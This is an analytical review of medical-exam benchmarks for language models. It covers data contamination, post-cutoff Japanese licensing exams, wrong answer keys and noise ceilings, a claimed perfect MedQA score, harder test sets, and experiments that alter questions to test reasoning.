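
Quizzes can also test closed models for contamination. The model sees several versions of a question and has to pick the one with the original wording. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used such a quiz on several editions of Poland's medical exams, but cautions that it measures only exposure to the questions, which are much easier to find than the answers. A web search for the questions found a few from the general medical exam and none from the specialist exams. If an answer key contains mistakes, another warning sign would be a score higher than a perfect solver could get, since memorization is the most likely way to reproduce those mistakes.

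The best evidence that contamination raised scores comes from open models. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports contamination ratios of 0.252 for MedGemma 27B and 0.118 for Llama 3.3 70B, and much lower ones for three other models. When the researchers kept only 200 uncontaminated questions, the accuracy of MedGemma and Llama fell notably. If the remaining questions were simply harder, the other models' accuracy should have fallen similarly. The quality of the models' written reasoning, which the researchers scored separately, hardly changed.

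### An exam held after the cutoff

The cleanest solution is to test a model on questions written after the developer collected its training data. Nori and colleagues did this by testing o1-preview on Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its main training data end.

The exam has 400 questions. Nori and colleagues dropped those with images or more than one correct answer, which left 275 five-option questions in Japanese. o1-preview scored 98.2% (270 of 275) and GPT-4o scored 92.7%. Human candidates need about 80% to pass. Like o1-preview's headline score on MedQA, the 98.2% probably comes from voting; without it, the model scored 95.6%.

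Nori and colleagues conclude that o1-preview's performance does not come merely from memorizing well-known benchmarks. That seems right, since memory of these 275 items can't explain the result if the cutoff is accurate. A small doubt remains because a cutoff describes the main training data, and a developer may add newer material in later stages. OpenAI had time to do so, as it released o1-preview seven months after the exam.

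The result still leaves several other explanations for such a high score:

- Exams ask about the same diseases and drugs year after year. The 2024 questions were new, but many of their patterns were probably not.
- The questions seem to be easier than MedQA's. GPT-4o did about 8 points better on them than on MedQA, so a high score on the Japanese exam does not show that the MedQA score is free of contamination.
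- The researchers removed the image questions, which later models still find harder than text.

The Japanese test also supports o1-preview's high score better than it supports the model's lead over GPT-4o. Without voting, that lead is only about 3 points on this test, compared with more than 10 on MedQA. Either the Japanese questions were too easy to separate the two models, or part of the MedQA gap came from something other than reasoning. The 275 questions are too few to tell which.

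Newly written questions serve the same purpose as a new exam, but researchers rarely have enough of them. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports 73.0% on 100 questions that physicians wrote after the data collection ended, compared with an average of 75.12% on the usual benchmarks, and says that this rules out memorization. With 100 questions, the margin of error is almost 9 points, so the result is consistent with either no contamination or a substantial amount.

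*LiveMedBench* (2026) has more data, though it uses clinical cases rather than exam questions. It compared 38 models' scores on all its cases with their scores on cases published after each model's cutoff. Thirty-two of the models scored lower on the newer cases, with drops of up to 3.99%. The study attributes this to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the newer cases could also be harder. Because the full set includes the newer cases, the gap between older and newer cases is somewhat larger than the reported drops.

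### Japan's 2019 and 2025 exams

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, compared models' scores on the 2019 and 2025 editions of the Japanese exam. In August 2025 they tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on. They kept the image questions and those with several correct answers, and excluded only seven questions from 2019, which were invalid or had images that were not public. The percentages below combine their counts for image and text questions.

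| Model | Knowledge cutoff | 2019 exam (393 questions) | 2025 exam (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 95.9% | 96.3% |

If the models had relied on memory, they should have done better on the 2019 exam, which had been public for years. Two did slightly better on it and two slightly worse, and none of the differences was significant. Across all four models, accuracy was 96.4% on the old exam and 96.3% on the new one.

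However, the 2025 exam was easier for human candidates, which could hide a benefit from having memorized the 2019 questions. At least 90% of students correctly answered 59.5% of the 2025 questions, compared with 50.6% in 2019. Reweighting the 2025 results to match the difficulty of the 2019 exam gives the models an average of about 96.0%, so they still score only about 0.4 points higher on the 2019 exam.

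Liu, Okuhara and colleagues state that none of the models had access to the 2025 questions, because Japan's health ministry published them on April 28, after all four cutoffs. But the exam takes place in February, which was before Claude's cutoff, though after those of GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini (by only about a month for Gemini). Candidates and preparatory schools could have discussed the questions online by March, so contamination can't be ruled out for Claude. Any contamination seems to have made little difference, since Claude and GPT-5 both got 385 questions right.

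The study could also miss a small effect, because the uncertainty on each model's difference between years is about 2 to 3 points. It included no direct test for memorization. But the scores on the new exam limit how much memorization could matter, since a model that gets 96% of unseen questions right can gain at most 4 points from having seen them. The high scores on image questions from 2025, between 91% and 96%, also partly weaken the objection that Nori and colleagues had removed the hard part of the exam.

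### Looking up the answer during the test

A knowledge cutoff does not prevent contamination if the model can search the web during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of such contamination. At the first level, the search results include web addresses that contain the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the second, the model retrieves material about the question that narrows down the possible answers. At the third, it finds a page with both the question and the correct answer, and only has to copy the answer.

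A model that looks up "lithium and thiazides" in a drug reference is not cheating, since a careful doctor would do the same. But if it searches for the whole vignette and finds the practice question on AMBOSS, the score no longer measures medical ability. Reviewers can distinguish the two cases with a complete log of the pages the model opened, so this kind of contamination is easier to prove than the others.

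At least one published MedQA score, the 91.1% reached by Google's Med-Gemini, involved web search during both training and testing, according to Nori and colleagues. Web search is mainly a concern with research agents and chat products, because a model called through its programming interface normally has no search tool. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues used the chat products and turned search off where they could. Grok-4 had no such switch, so they told it in the prompt not to search. It is not known whether it sometimes searched anyway.

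### How much of the scores contamination can explain

Contamination probably adds at most a few points to the leading models' MedQA scores of around 95%. The measured effects are small: about 1 point on MedMCQA for Med-PaLM 2, 0.4 points between the Japanese exams after adjusting for difficulty, and drops of up to 4% on new cases in *LiveMedBench*. The models also do about as well on unseen Japanese exams as on MedQA. The figure of a few points is an estimate, because nobody outside the companies can check which MedQA questions were in the training data of o1 or GPT-5.

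Contamination also can't easily explain why reasoning models beat ordinary ones. MedQA was online before developers trained GPT-4o or o1-preview, so both could have learned from it. *OpenMedEval*, a test of 172 open models, makes a similar argument from its reasoning models' lead of 20 to 40 points over general models of comparable or larger size. The paper calls this only suggestive, since memory could raise every model's score while reasoning decides the ranking. The argument is also weaker because training for reasoning may add exam questions, as the 4,015 overlapping examples show, which would give the reasoning model more exposure than the ordinary one.

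Contamination may account for much more of the scores of individual open models. The accuracy of MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.3 70B fell when researchers removed the contaminated questions. Training on the test items probably also explains Llama-3-8b's surprisingly high score on MedMCQA's eye questions.

For the strongest models, the post-cutoff exams support the claim that they would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. They don't show that the models reason through each case. Next year's exam may well include another question about lithium and thiazides, and a model that has learned the pattern will answer it correctly without having seen that question. Researchers test for reasoning by altering the questions.

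## Saturation and faulty answer keys

Researchers need to check the original exam questions for faults before altering them to test for reasoning. Some MedQA questions lack a figure needed to answer them, and some have the wrong answer in the key. These faults hardly mattered when models got 60% or 70% of the questions right. The leading models now miss about one question in 25, so a few dozen faulty questions could account for much of what they miss.

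### When a test stops separating the leaders

A test is saturated when leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. *MedQA* (2026), a ranking by the independent testing company Vals AI, is a clear example. In April 2026, o1 still ranked first with 96.52%, sixteen months after its release. The next eight models, all from OpenAI and Google, scored within half a point of it. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models.

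Vals AI used 2,000 MedQA questions, so each score near 96% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and the ranking of the top nine models means very little. If the results are treated as independent, reducing the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores to half a point would take about 12,000 questions, which is nearly the whole English part of MedQA.

Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being compared. In the same ranking, DeepSeek-R1 scores 90.8%, GPT-4o 88.2% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 62.6%, so MedQA can still help a hospital choose a small model to run on its own computers. It can also help buyers find a less expensive model, since GPT-5 Mini scored within half a point of o1 at a thirtieth of the price per output token. Vals AI's note that almost all recent models score over 95% is an overstatement, since its own table lists GPT-5.2 at 94.1%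 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.1%.

### The noise ceiling

Scores can also level off below 100% because the answer key contains errors. Shao and colleagues had medical students check the questions for their benchmark, and one of the discarded questions asked which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The dataset's answer was the ninth nerve, but the correct answer is the fifth, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

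The noise ceiling is the score that a solver who is always right would get, given the errors in the answer key. If a share e of the keys is wrong, this perfect solver loses those points and gets all the others:

noise ceiling = 1 − e

On a test of 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong keys, a solver that answered every question correctly would score 970, or 97%. A model that scored 985 must have agreed with at least 15 wrong keys, because at most 970 of its points could come from questions with correct keys. A model that scored 100% would have agreed with all 30 wrong keys.

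Luck can't explain that many matches, because a model that errs on 5% of questions and picks its wrong answers at random would match about 0.5 of 30 wrong keys on average (30 × 0.05 × ⅓). The model may have memorized the keys, or it may share a mistake with whoever wrote the question, for example because both learned from the same outdated guideline.

The simple formula assumes that every question has exactly one right answer, that the text contains enough information to find it, and that someone has counted the wrong keys correctly. Real tests break the first two assumptions. If a share m of the questions lacks information and the solver guesses these correctly with probability g, and a further share a has two defensible answers, the ceiling becomes

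1 − e − m(1 − g) − a/2

### Physicians relabel MedQA

Google's researchers estimated these shares in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), the paper that introduced Med-Gemini. At least three US physicians reviewed each question in the MedQA test set, judging the official answer and noting any missing information. For each question, the researchers then repeatedly drew three votes at a time and counted a fault only when all three agreed there was one.

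| Fault | Share of MedQA | Questions (of 1,273) | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information, such as a figure | 3.8% | About 48 | 94% |
| Probably a wrong key | 2.9% | About 37 | 87.6% |
| More than one correct answer | 0.7% | About 9 | 94.6% |

These shares give a perfect solver a ceiling of 93.9% if it has to guess at random among four options whenever information is missing, and 96.8% if it can work out all of those answers from the remaining text. The best full-set MedQA scores since o1-preview, from 94.3% to 96.6%, lie between these two ceilings. The leading models may therefore have almost no room left to improve on MedQA, except by matching wrong answer keys.

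Med-Gemini seems to have matched at least about 20 of the 37 wrong answer keys. It scored 91.1% on the full set, or about 113 errors, and 91.8% without the faulty questions, or about 97 errors on the roughly 1,179 that remained. So only about 16 of its errors were on faulty questions. Even if all 16 were on questions with wrong keys, its answers matched the keys on the rest of the 37.

Google trained the model partly on MedQA's training questions and let it search the web, so it could have learned the keys or the question writers' habits. The physicians could also be wrong. They worked in primary care, and many MedQA questions test basic science that a family doctor rarely uses. If they were wrong, MedQA has fewer wrong keys than the table suggests, and its ceiling is higher.

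The number of questions counted as faulty also depends on how many reviewers must agree. When a majority of the committee was enough, the team discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, nearly three times as many, and Med-Gemini's score rose to 92.9%.

Faulty keys can be far more common in other medical benchmarks. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the data for the reference answers. Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model recalculate each answer with web search and code, and accepted a result when at least four agreed. They found that at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate, and that scoring against the original answers understated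 the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points.

Three physicians then recalculated 50 cases, mostly without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the original ones 20%. Ye and colleagues picked cases where the two answers differed most, so the 20% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

They also trained one model with rewards based on the original answers and another with rewards based on the recalculated ones. The second scored 13.5 points higher on the cases that physicians had labeled. Reinforcement learning on a faulty key rewards a model for learning the key's mistakes, which can also push the model's score above the noise ceiling.

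### What lay behind o1-preview's errors

Liu and colleagues started with the 63 of 1,273 MedQA questions that o1-preview, which they call "o1", got wrong. They compared each one with the version on the website it came from.

Fourteen questions (22%) had lost a figure that the solver needed. In one, the solver must say what is wrong with a patient whose pressure-volume loop "is shown", but MedQA contains only text. Another twelve (19%) were ambiguous, and the websites had since corrected them. For one of these, MedQA still has the old version, in which a three-month-old has a heart murmur and the solver must name the associated abnormality. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to a deletion on chromosome 22 rather than to the mother's drinking.

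Of o1-preview's 63 errors, 26 (41%) involved flawed questions, and Liu and colleagues count the other 37 as real errors. Excluding those 26 questions raises the model's score from 95.1% to 97.0%.

The audit covered only the questions that o1-preview got wrong, so the 41% is a share of its errors, and the test set contains at least 26 flawed questions. The Google team's physicians flagged about 94. O1-preview presumably matched the key on many flawed questions, sometimes by guessing what a missing figure showed and sometimes by agreeing with a wrong key. Auditing only wrong answers can raise the score but not lower it, because any undeserved points stay in place.

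Some of the 37 "real" errors may also be due to wrong keys, because Liu and colleagues had no category for a wrong key that the website hadn't corrected.

O1-preview and o3-mini flagged none of the 26 flawed questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Liu and colleagues tested later, flagged five as missing a figure and one as ambiguous. The models were asked only to answer the questions, so they might have flagged more if asked directly to check them. Still, a model that confidently interprets a missing scan has a weakness that accuracy on MedQA can't reveal, and its answer may even be marked correct.

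Liu and colleagues sorted the 37 remaining errors into four types by reading the reasoning traces. They then gave the same questions to three other models and sorted those models' errors too.

| Type of error | Example | o1-preview | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | Stressing a man's asbestos exposure over his weight loss, anemia and heavy smoking | 11 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
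| Therapeutic decision | Choosing an add-on drug for tumor lysis syndrome and neglecting intravenous fluids | 11 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Calling social services for an injured baby before ordering an urgent head scan | 9 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Foundational principle | Misunderstanding what a P value assumes | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 37 | 19 | 22 | 23 |

The table includes only questions that o1-preview missed, so the totals don't show that it is the weakest of the four models. The others got just 38% to 49% of these questions right, which suggests that the questions are hard for models in general or that some of the answer keys are wrong. The differences between types are too small to support the paper's suggestion that each model has its own cognitive biases. The full o1 might also have a different profile, as it scored 3.5 points higher than o1-preview in Vals AI's ranking.

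In the last part of the study, Liu and colleagues tried to improve a model's reasoning by changing its internal activity. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, on an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They then artificially strengthened the features that were most active around words typical of reasoning. Accuracy on MedQA rose from 56.8% to 59.7%, then fell to 58.9% when they doubled the strength, while the reasoning traces grew much longer. Accuracy on PubMedQA improved by about 3 points, and the gain on MedMCQA could be due to chance. They did not try strengthening random features for comparison, so the experiment can't show that the reasoning features in particular caused the gains.

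### A perfect score on 660 questions

In September 2026 OpenEvidence, a US company with a medical search engine for doctors, announced that its new model Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA. The company calls this the first perfect score in history, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported that the company had already claimed 100% on the USMLE in August 2025. That score presumably came from sample or practice questions.

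TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin was tested on 660 MedQA questions, not all 1,273. To score 100% on the full set, it would have had to match about 37 answer keys that physicians consider wrong. On the 660 questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, which works out at 658, 655 and 654 correct answers.

Darwin therefore beat Fable 5 by two questions. If two equally good models disagree on only two questions, one or the other will get both right half the time, so the result is no evidence that Darwin is better.

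OpenEvidence arrived at the 660 by excluding questions, and it gave a second review to those that any of the tested models missed. TechTarget does not explain why OpenEvidence removed 613 questions, or 48% of the test set. Faulty questions probably do not account for all of them. The Google team's physicians would have removed about 94 by unanimous vote and at most about 266 by majority. At least about 347 questions must therefore have been removed for some other reason or under a much looser standard.

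The remaining questions were also far easier for Darwin's rivals. Fable 5 scored 96.6%, excluding refusals, in the test by Okonkwo and colleagues. At that rate it would have missed about 23 of the 660 questions, but it missed two. Different settings may explain part of the improvement, but much of it probably comes from the choice of questions.

Reviewing only the questions that models miss can inflate a score, by an amount that depends on how strict the reviewers are. In the earlier example of a 1,000-question test with 30 wrong keys, a model that got 960 of the 970 sound questions right and matched 12 of the wrong keys would score 97.2%, missing 28 questions.

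- Strict reviewers look at the 28 and remove only the 18 with wrong keys. The score becomes 972 out of 982, or 99.0%. Checking all 1,000 questions and removing all 30 faulty ones would also have given 99.0%.
- Lenient reviewers also remove eight of the ten real errors because the questions seem debatable. The score becomes 972 out of 974, or 99.8%. Equally debatable questions that the model got right stay in, because nobody looks at them again.

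Lenient reviewers would find many questions to remove, since a majority of physicians had doubts about as many as a fifth of MedQA's questions. Under OpenEvidence's rule, an error by any of the tested models triggered a review, so the rule did not obviously favor Darwin over the others. It mainly raises every model's score, which matters a great deal when the headline result is 100%.

A more convincing test would fix the list of questions before any model answered them. If models have already answered them, reviewers could check the missed questions mixed with a random sample of those that every model got right, without knowing which are which. The current result shows only that Darwin matched the answer key on every question in a subset that its own developer selected from MedQA, an independent benchmark.

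Outside testing of OpenEvidence's products has been less favorable. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* describes a *Nature Medicine* study, partly based on 500 multiple-choice exam questions, in which general models outperformed OpenEvidence's existing tool. The study did not test Darwin, and the company accused the researchers of bias and serious methodological errors.

### Building harder tests

Many researchers have responded to saturation with harder questions. The best-known result is *MedXpertQA*. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) collected 37,543 questions from two US licensing exams, 17 specialty board exams and several sources with many images, and kept only 4,460, of which 2,455 are text-only.

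1. The first filter removed questions that people found easy. For most questions, Zuo and colleagues knew what share of human test takers had chosen each option, and they measured difficulty with a Brier score: the average, over all options, of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢ is the share of people who chose it. If 70% choose the right answer and 10% choose each of three others, the score is 0.03. If only 30% are right and half choose the same wrong option, it is 0.19. Higher scores mean harder questions. This filter left 10,146.
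2. The second removed questions that AI models found easy. Eight models took part, and if any of the more basic ones got a question right four times out of four, it was out. This left 4,737.
3. Zuo and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the questions to make memorized versions less useful. The two models also added plausible wrong answers, so that each text question has ten options and blind guessing scores 10%.
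4. Licensed physicians reviewed every question, corrected most of the faults they found and deleted 223 questions.

This restored the gaps between models. O1 scored about 45% on the text questions and DeepSeek-R1 about 38%, although both score above 90% on MedQA. The room for scores to rise is already shrinking. Fierce Healthcare reports 72.8% for Darwin, which TechTarget says is ahead of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenEvidence also reports results on HealthBench Professional and NOHARM, which are closer to clinical work.

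Filtering for difficulty favors questions with wrong keys. Capable people and models are marked wrong when they answer these questions correctly, so the questions look hard and stay in. If 2% of the 26,675 original text questions had wrong keys (about 530) and all of those passed the two difficulty filters, they would make up a fifth of the 2,612 text questions left at that point. That is a worst case, and the physicians' review will have caught many of them. But the filtering makes this review much more important than it would be for an ordinary exam, and without a separate audit nobody can tell whether MedXpertQA's noise ceiling is 98% or 85%.

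It is also unclear where the extra difficulty comes from. A question can be hard because it takes many steps to solve, because it depends on a rare fact, or because several of the ten options are nearly right. Going by the shares Thapa and colleagues report in their classification, about two thirds of MedXpertQA's questions are reasoning-heavy, almost the same as in MedQA. MedXpertQA's reasoning-heavy questions may need more steps, but since the mix of question types is so similar, rarer knowledge and closer options probably explain a good part of the 50-point drop in o1's score.

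Rare knowledge is still useful to specialists, and a general doctor might consult a model precisely because a case is unusual. A higher MedXpertQA score is decent evidence that a model knows more specialist medicine. It is weaker evidence of better clinical ability overall, because much of a doctor's work is getting common things right, and the filters remove questions that most candidates and models can answer. The question about lithium and a thiazide would probably have been filtered out, though a doctor who missed that interaction could seriously harm a patient.

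## Whether models still answer correctly when the questions are changed

Harder questions show how much a model knows, but they don't show how it arrives at an answer. To study that, researchers take questions that models usually get right, change something about them and check whether the answers survive. Their argument runs like this:

1. A solver who reasons through a case can cope with a change that leaves the medicine intact.
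2. When researchers make such changes, the models' accuracy falls.
3. Therefore the models rely at least partly on patterns, such as familiar wording or an option they expect to see.

One way to change the question about the woman on lithium is to replace the correct option, "hydrochlorothiazide", with "None of the other answers". A solver who has worked out that a thiazide caused her symptoms will see that no thiazide is listed and choose the new option. A solver that only associates "lithium" with "hydrochlorothiazide" can no longer pick that word and may choose amlodipine instead.

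The conclusion follows only if the changed question is about as hard as the original and people who reason through cases can still answer it correctly. Most of the experiments check at most one of these conditions.

### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers." A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought.

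| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Net questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 | 26 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. In the paper's text, the same three middle drops are matched to different models, with Claude losing 23 questions, Gemini 25 and GPT-4o 18. The table is safer to rely on because its counts and percentages agree, but which of those three models belongs in which row is still uncertain. The published confidence intervals are also doubtful, because every limit is a whole number of 74ths, so they seem to have been calculated from 74 questions instead of 68.

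Bedi and colleagues report that even R1's drop is statistically significant. Under the exact McNemar test, the drop is significant only if R1 lost six correct answers and gained none (P = 0.03). If it lost seven and gained one, P would be 0.07.

The difference between the two kinds of model is more reliable than any single row. All six models wrote out their steps, but the two trained to reason got 6 and 11 fewer questions right, while the four ordinary ones got between 18 and 26 fewer right. An ordinary model whose score falls from 81% to 43% evidently depended heavily on having the expected answer in the list.

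The drop may not be entirely a failure of reasoning, though. Exam questions ask for the best of the available options, so when the best one is removed, a solver who follows that convention picks the second best. Choosing "None of the other answers" requires rejecting every option, which is a different and probably harder task. The clinician's check excluded 32 of the 100 altered questions from the test set, which shows how often this difference matters. Only one clinician checked each question, and a second might have rejected more.

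No doctors took the altered test either. If they had also answered six fewer of the 68 questions correctly, R1's result would be unremarkable. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary models from 2024 relied on the answer options, but weak evidence about the reasoning models.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 17 models, including the newer GPT-5.2. They replaced the correct option with "None of the Above" in MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. Every model was worse at choosing "None of the Above" than at choosing the correct answer when it was listed. On the *JAMA* cases, with three wrong options, GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about half the time.

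GPT-5.2 chose the new option in 25% of cases when it read "I don't know", the rate expected from blind guessing among four options, and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's ability to find right answers and its ability to decline wrong ones a "humility deficit", and found that it generally grows with model size.

It's hard to say how much of this is a lack of humility. A model that identifies the disease but doesn't find it among the options has the correct answer, so "I don't know" would be an odd choice, and a doctor might not pick it either. "None of the Above" is a fairer test, but it has the problem of the second-best option, and a clinician can hardly check thousands of altered questions as closely as Bedi and colleagues' clinician checked 100.

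Asking GPT-5.2 for a chain of thought lowered its accuracy on MedQA by 11.5 points even when the correct answer was among the options. A drop that large is surprising because the earlier GPT-5 scored 96% on MedQA, and it may come from the settings or from the way the program read the answers. Across all 17 models, the chain-of-thought prompt added 4.0 points on MedQA when the models had to choose "None of the Above" and only 0.7 when the correct answer was listed. This fits the reasoning models' better results in the smaller study, because rejecting every option takes more steps than recognizing the right one.

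### Questions written to trigger a habit

Instead of altering old questions, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 new ones. Their test, mARC-QA, is built around the *Einstellung* effect, a term from psychology for a habit of thought that keeps a person from seeing a better solution. Each question uses at least one of these devices:

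- A familiar cue appears next to a fact that rules out the familiar answer. A drowsy patient takes an anticoagulant, which normally suggests a brain bleed and an urgent scan, but this patient was born without a brain.
- The usual test or treatment looks tempting, but the vignette gives too little information to justify it. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information.
- A number lies near a familiar threshold for treatment, and the context makes that threshold the wrong one to use.

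Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, a follow-up by largely the same team, write the first device out as logic:

bleeding in the brain → the patient has a brain

anencephaly → the patient has no brain

therefore: anencephaly → no bleeding in the brain

The last line overrides the habit of assuming that a patient on an anticoagulant probably has a bleed. The lithium question would work the same way if it added that the woman's blood contained no detectable lithium. Her tremor and unsteady walk would still suggest lithium toxicity, but something else would have to be the cause.

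The questions are strange, but they need little specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models all scored significantly lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% each, and o1 at 48%.

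Some mistakes were absurd. Asked about an unreliable blood pressure reading, o1 recommended measuring it again on the forehead with a special cuff, which doesn't exist. The models were also overconfident. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and the leading models' answers were far more consistent across the runs than their accuracy justified.

R1 beat V3 by only 2 points, which is surprising because reasoning models held up so much better when "None of the other answers" was an option. The prompts may be part of the reason, because they included solved examples, which the DeepSeek team found make R1 perform worse.

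### The follow-up a few months later

In January 2026 Shidara and colleagues published results for newer models on the same 100 questions, with each reasoning model set to its highest effort. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 75.1%, but its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. GPT-5.1 also answered the blood pressure question correctly. Its answer treated the reading as unreliable and based treatment on the patient's condition.

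The best score rose by 23 points on identical questions, which is too much to be explained by chance. The claim of "human level" is less certain because the human average comes from only five people and has a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 75%. The interval for Claude's score is much narrower, at 74% to 76%, but it mostly reflects variation between runs. A different set of 100 questions could easily have moved the score by 8 points.

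Shidara and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the models may be less prone than doctors to this kind of fixation. On the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong, the physicians scored 36%, while Claude was reliably right on 55% and the top five models on 55% to 70%.

This comparison is unfair to the physicians, because their own errors determined which questions went into it. Suppose that all 100 questions were equally hard and each physician missed 34% of them at random. A majority of the physicians would then be wrong on the same 22 or so questions, and their average on those would be about 35%. The real figures, 20 questions and 36%, are almost the same. The 20 questions may just be ones that several physicians happened to miss, rather than ones that are especially likely to mislead people. R1's results also suggest this, as it averaged 51% on these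 questions and 52% on the whole test.

Kim and colleagues used the same 20 questions to argue that the test is sound. If the answer key were faulty, they reasoned, both people and models should waver on those questions, but R1 was consistently right on nine of them and consistently wrong on eight. Consistent wrong answers don't rule out a faulty key, since a model that reliably gives the true answer will be marked wrong every time if the key is wrong. Kim and colleagues also read the eight questions that both R1 and the physicians missed and found no systematic flaw, which is better evidence.

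### What the reversal shows

Together, the two papers are evidence against the idea that language models are inherently inflexible. Kim and colleagues attributed the errors partly to training models to predict the next token, which favors familiar continuations. The newer models also start with that training, so the errors o1 and R1 made were not an unavoidable result of it.

The physicians' score of 66% is a problem for the argument from altered questions. Doctors presumably reason about patients, yet they missed about a third of questions that a new graduate should be able to answer. A familiar cue can mislead someone who is reasoning, so a mistake on such a question doesn't prove that a model only matches patterns. The model's mistakes have to be compared with the mistakes people make.

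But a rise in the score doesn't prove better reasoning either. The questions are public, so later models may have been trained on them. Newer models may also be more cautious and choose the option to seek more information more often. They would then gain points wherever that option is correct, whether or not they used the fact that rules out the usual answer. Pairs of questions would distinguish caution from better reasoning. One version would contain the decisive fact and the other would omit it, making the usual answer correct, so a model that always asked for more information would get the second version wrong. Both papers acknowledge that nobody has formally validated the test as a measure of the *Einstellung* effect.

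Any fixed set of trick questions also becomes less useful as developers become familiar with it and models are exposed to it. MCML (2026), a machine-learning institute in Munich, presents dynamic red-teaming as a way to find weaknesses in medical AI that static benchmarks may miss. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

### Removing the answer options

A simpler change is to delete the answer options and ask the model to write its own answer. The question still tests the same medical knowledge, but the model can no longer work backward from the options.

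In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) tested both models with and without answer options on 162 vignettes from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. DeepSeek-R1 got 140 right with the options (86.4%) and 131 without them (80.9%). Gemini 3 Pro got 147 right with them (90.7%) and 144 without (88.9%). Neither drop is statistically significant.

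Some drop is inevitable, because a solver who doesn't know the answer can no longer guess. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among ten options on the rest, its multiple-choice score will be

k + (1 − k) / 10

If k is the score without options, this gives 82.8% for R1 and 90.0% for Gemini. Gemini actually scored only about one question higher, while R1 scored about six questions higher. The options may therefore have helped R1 a little beyond blind guessing, perhaps by letting it rule some of them out.

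The result is encouraging, with two reservations. Bajwa and colleagues ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and when the questions came without answer options, R1 cited about 19 sources per answer and Gemini about 22. The models may therefore have relied partly on search results rather than on their training, and the questions themselves are online. Clinicians on the team also had to judge whether each free-text answer meant the same as the key, which leaves more room for leniency than checking a letter.

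### Short answers and ranked lists

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) compared three answer formats: multiple choice, one short answer, and a list of possible answers with the most likely first. The scores are averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health questions in MMLU-Pro, so even the strong models score far below their usual MedQA results. A language model judged the short answers and the lists.

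| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Answer anywhere in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 49.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.7% | 47.0% | 61.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.0% | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| m1 (7 billion parameters) | 39.3% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
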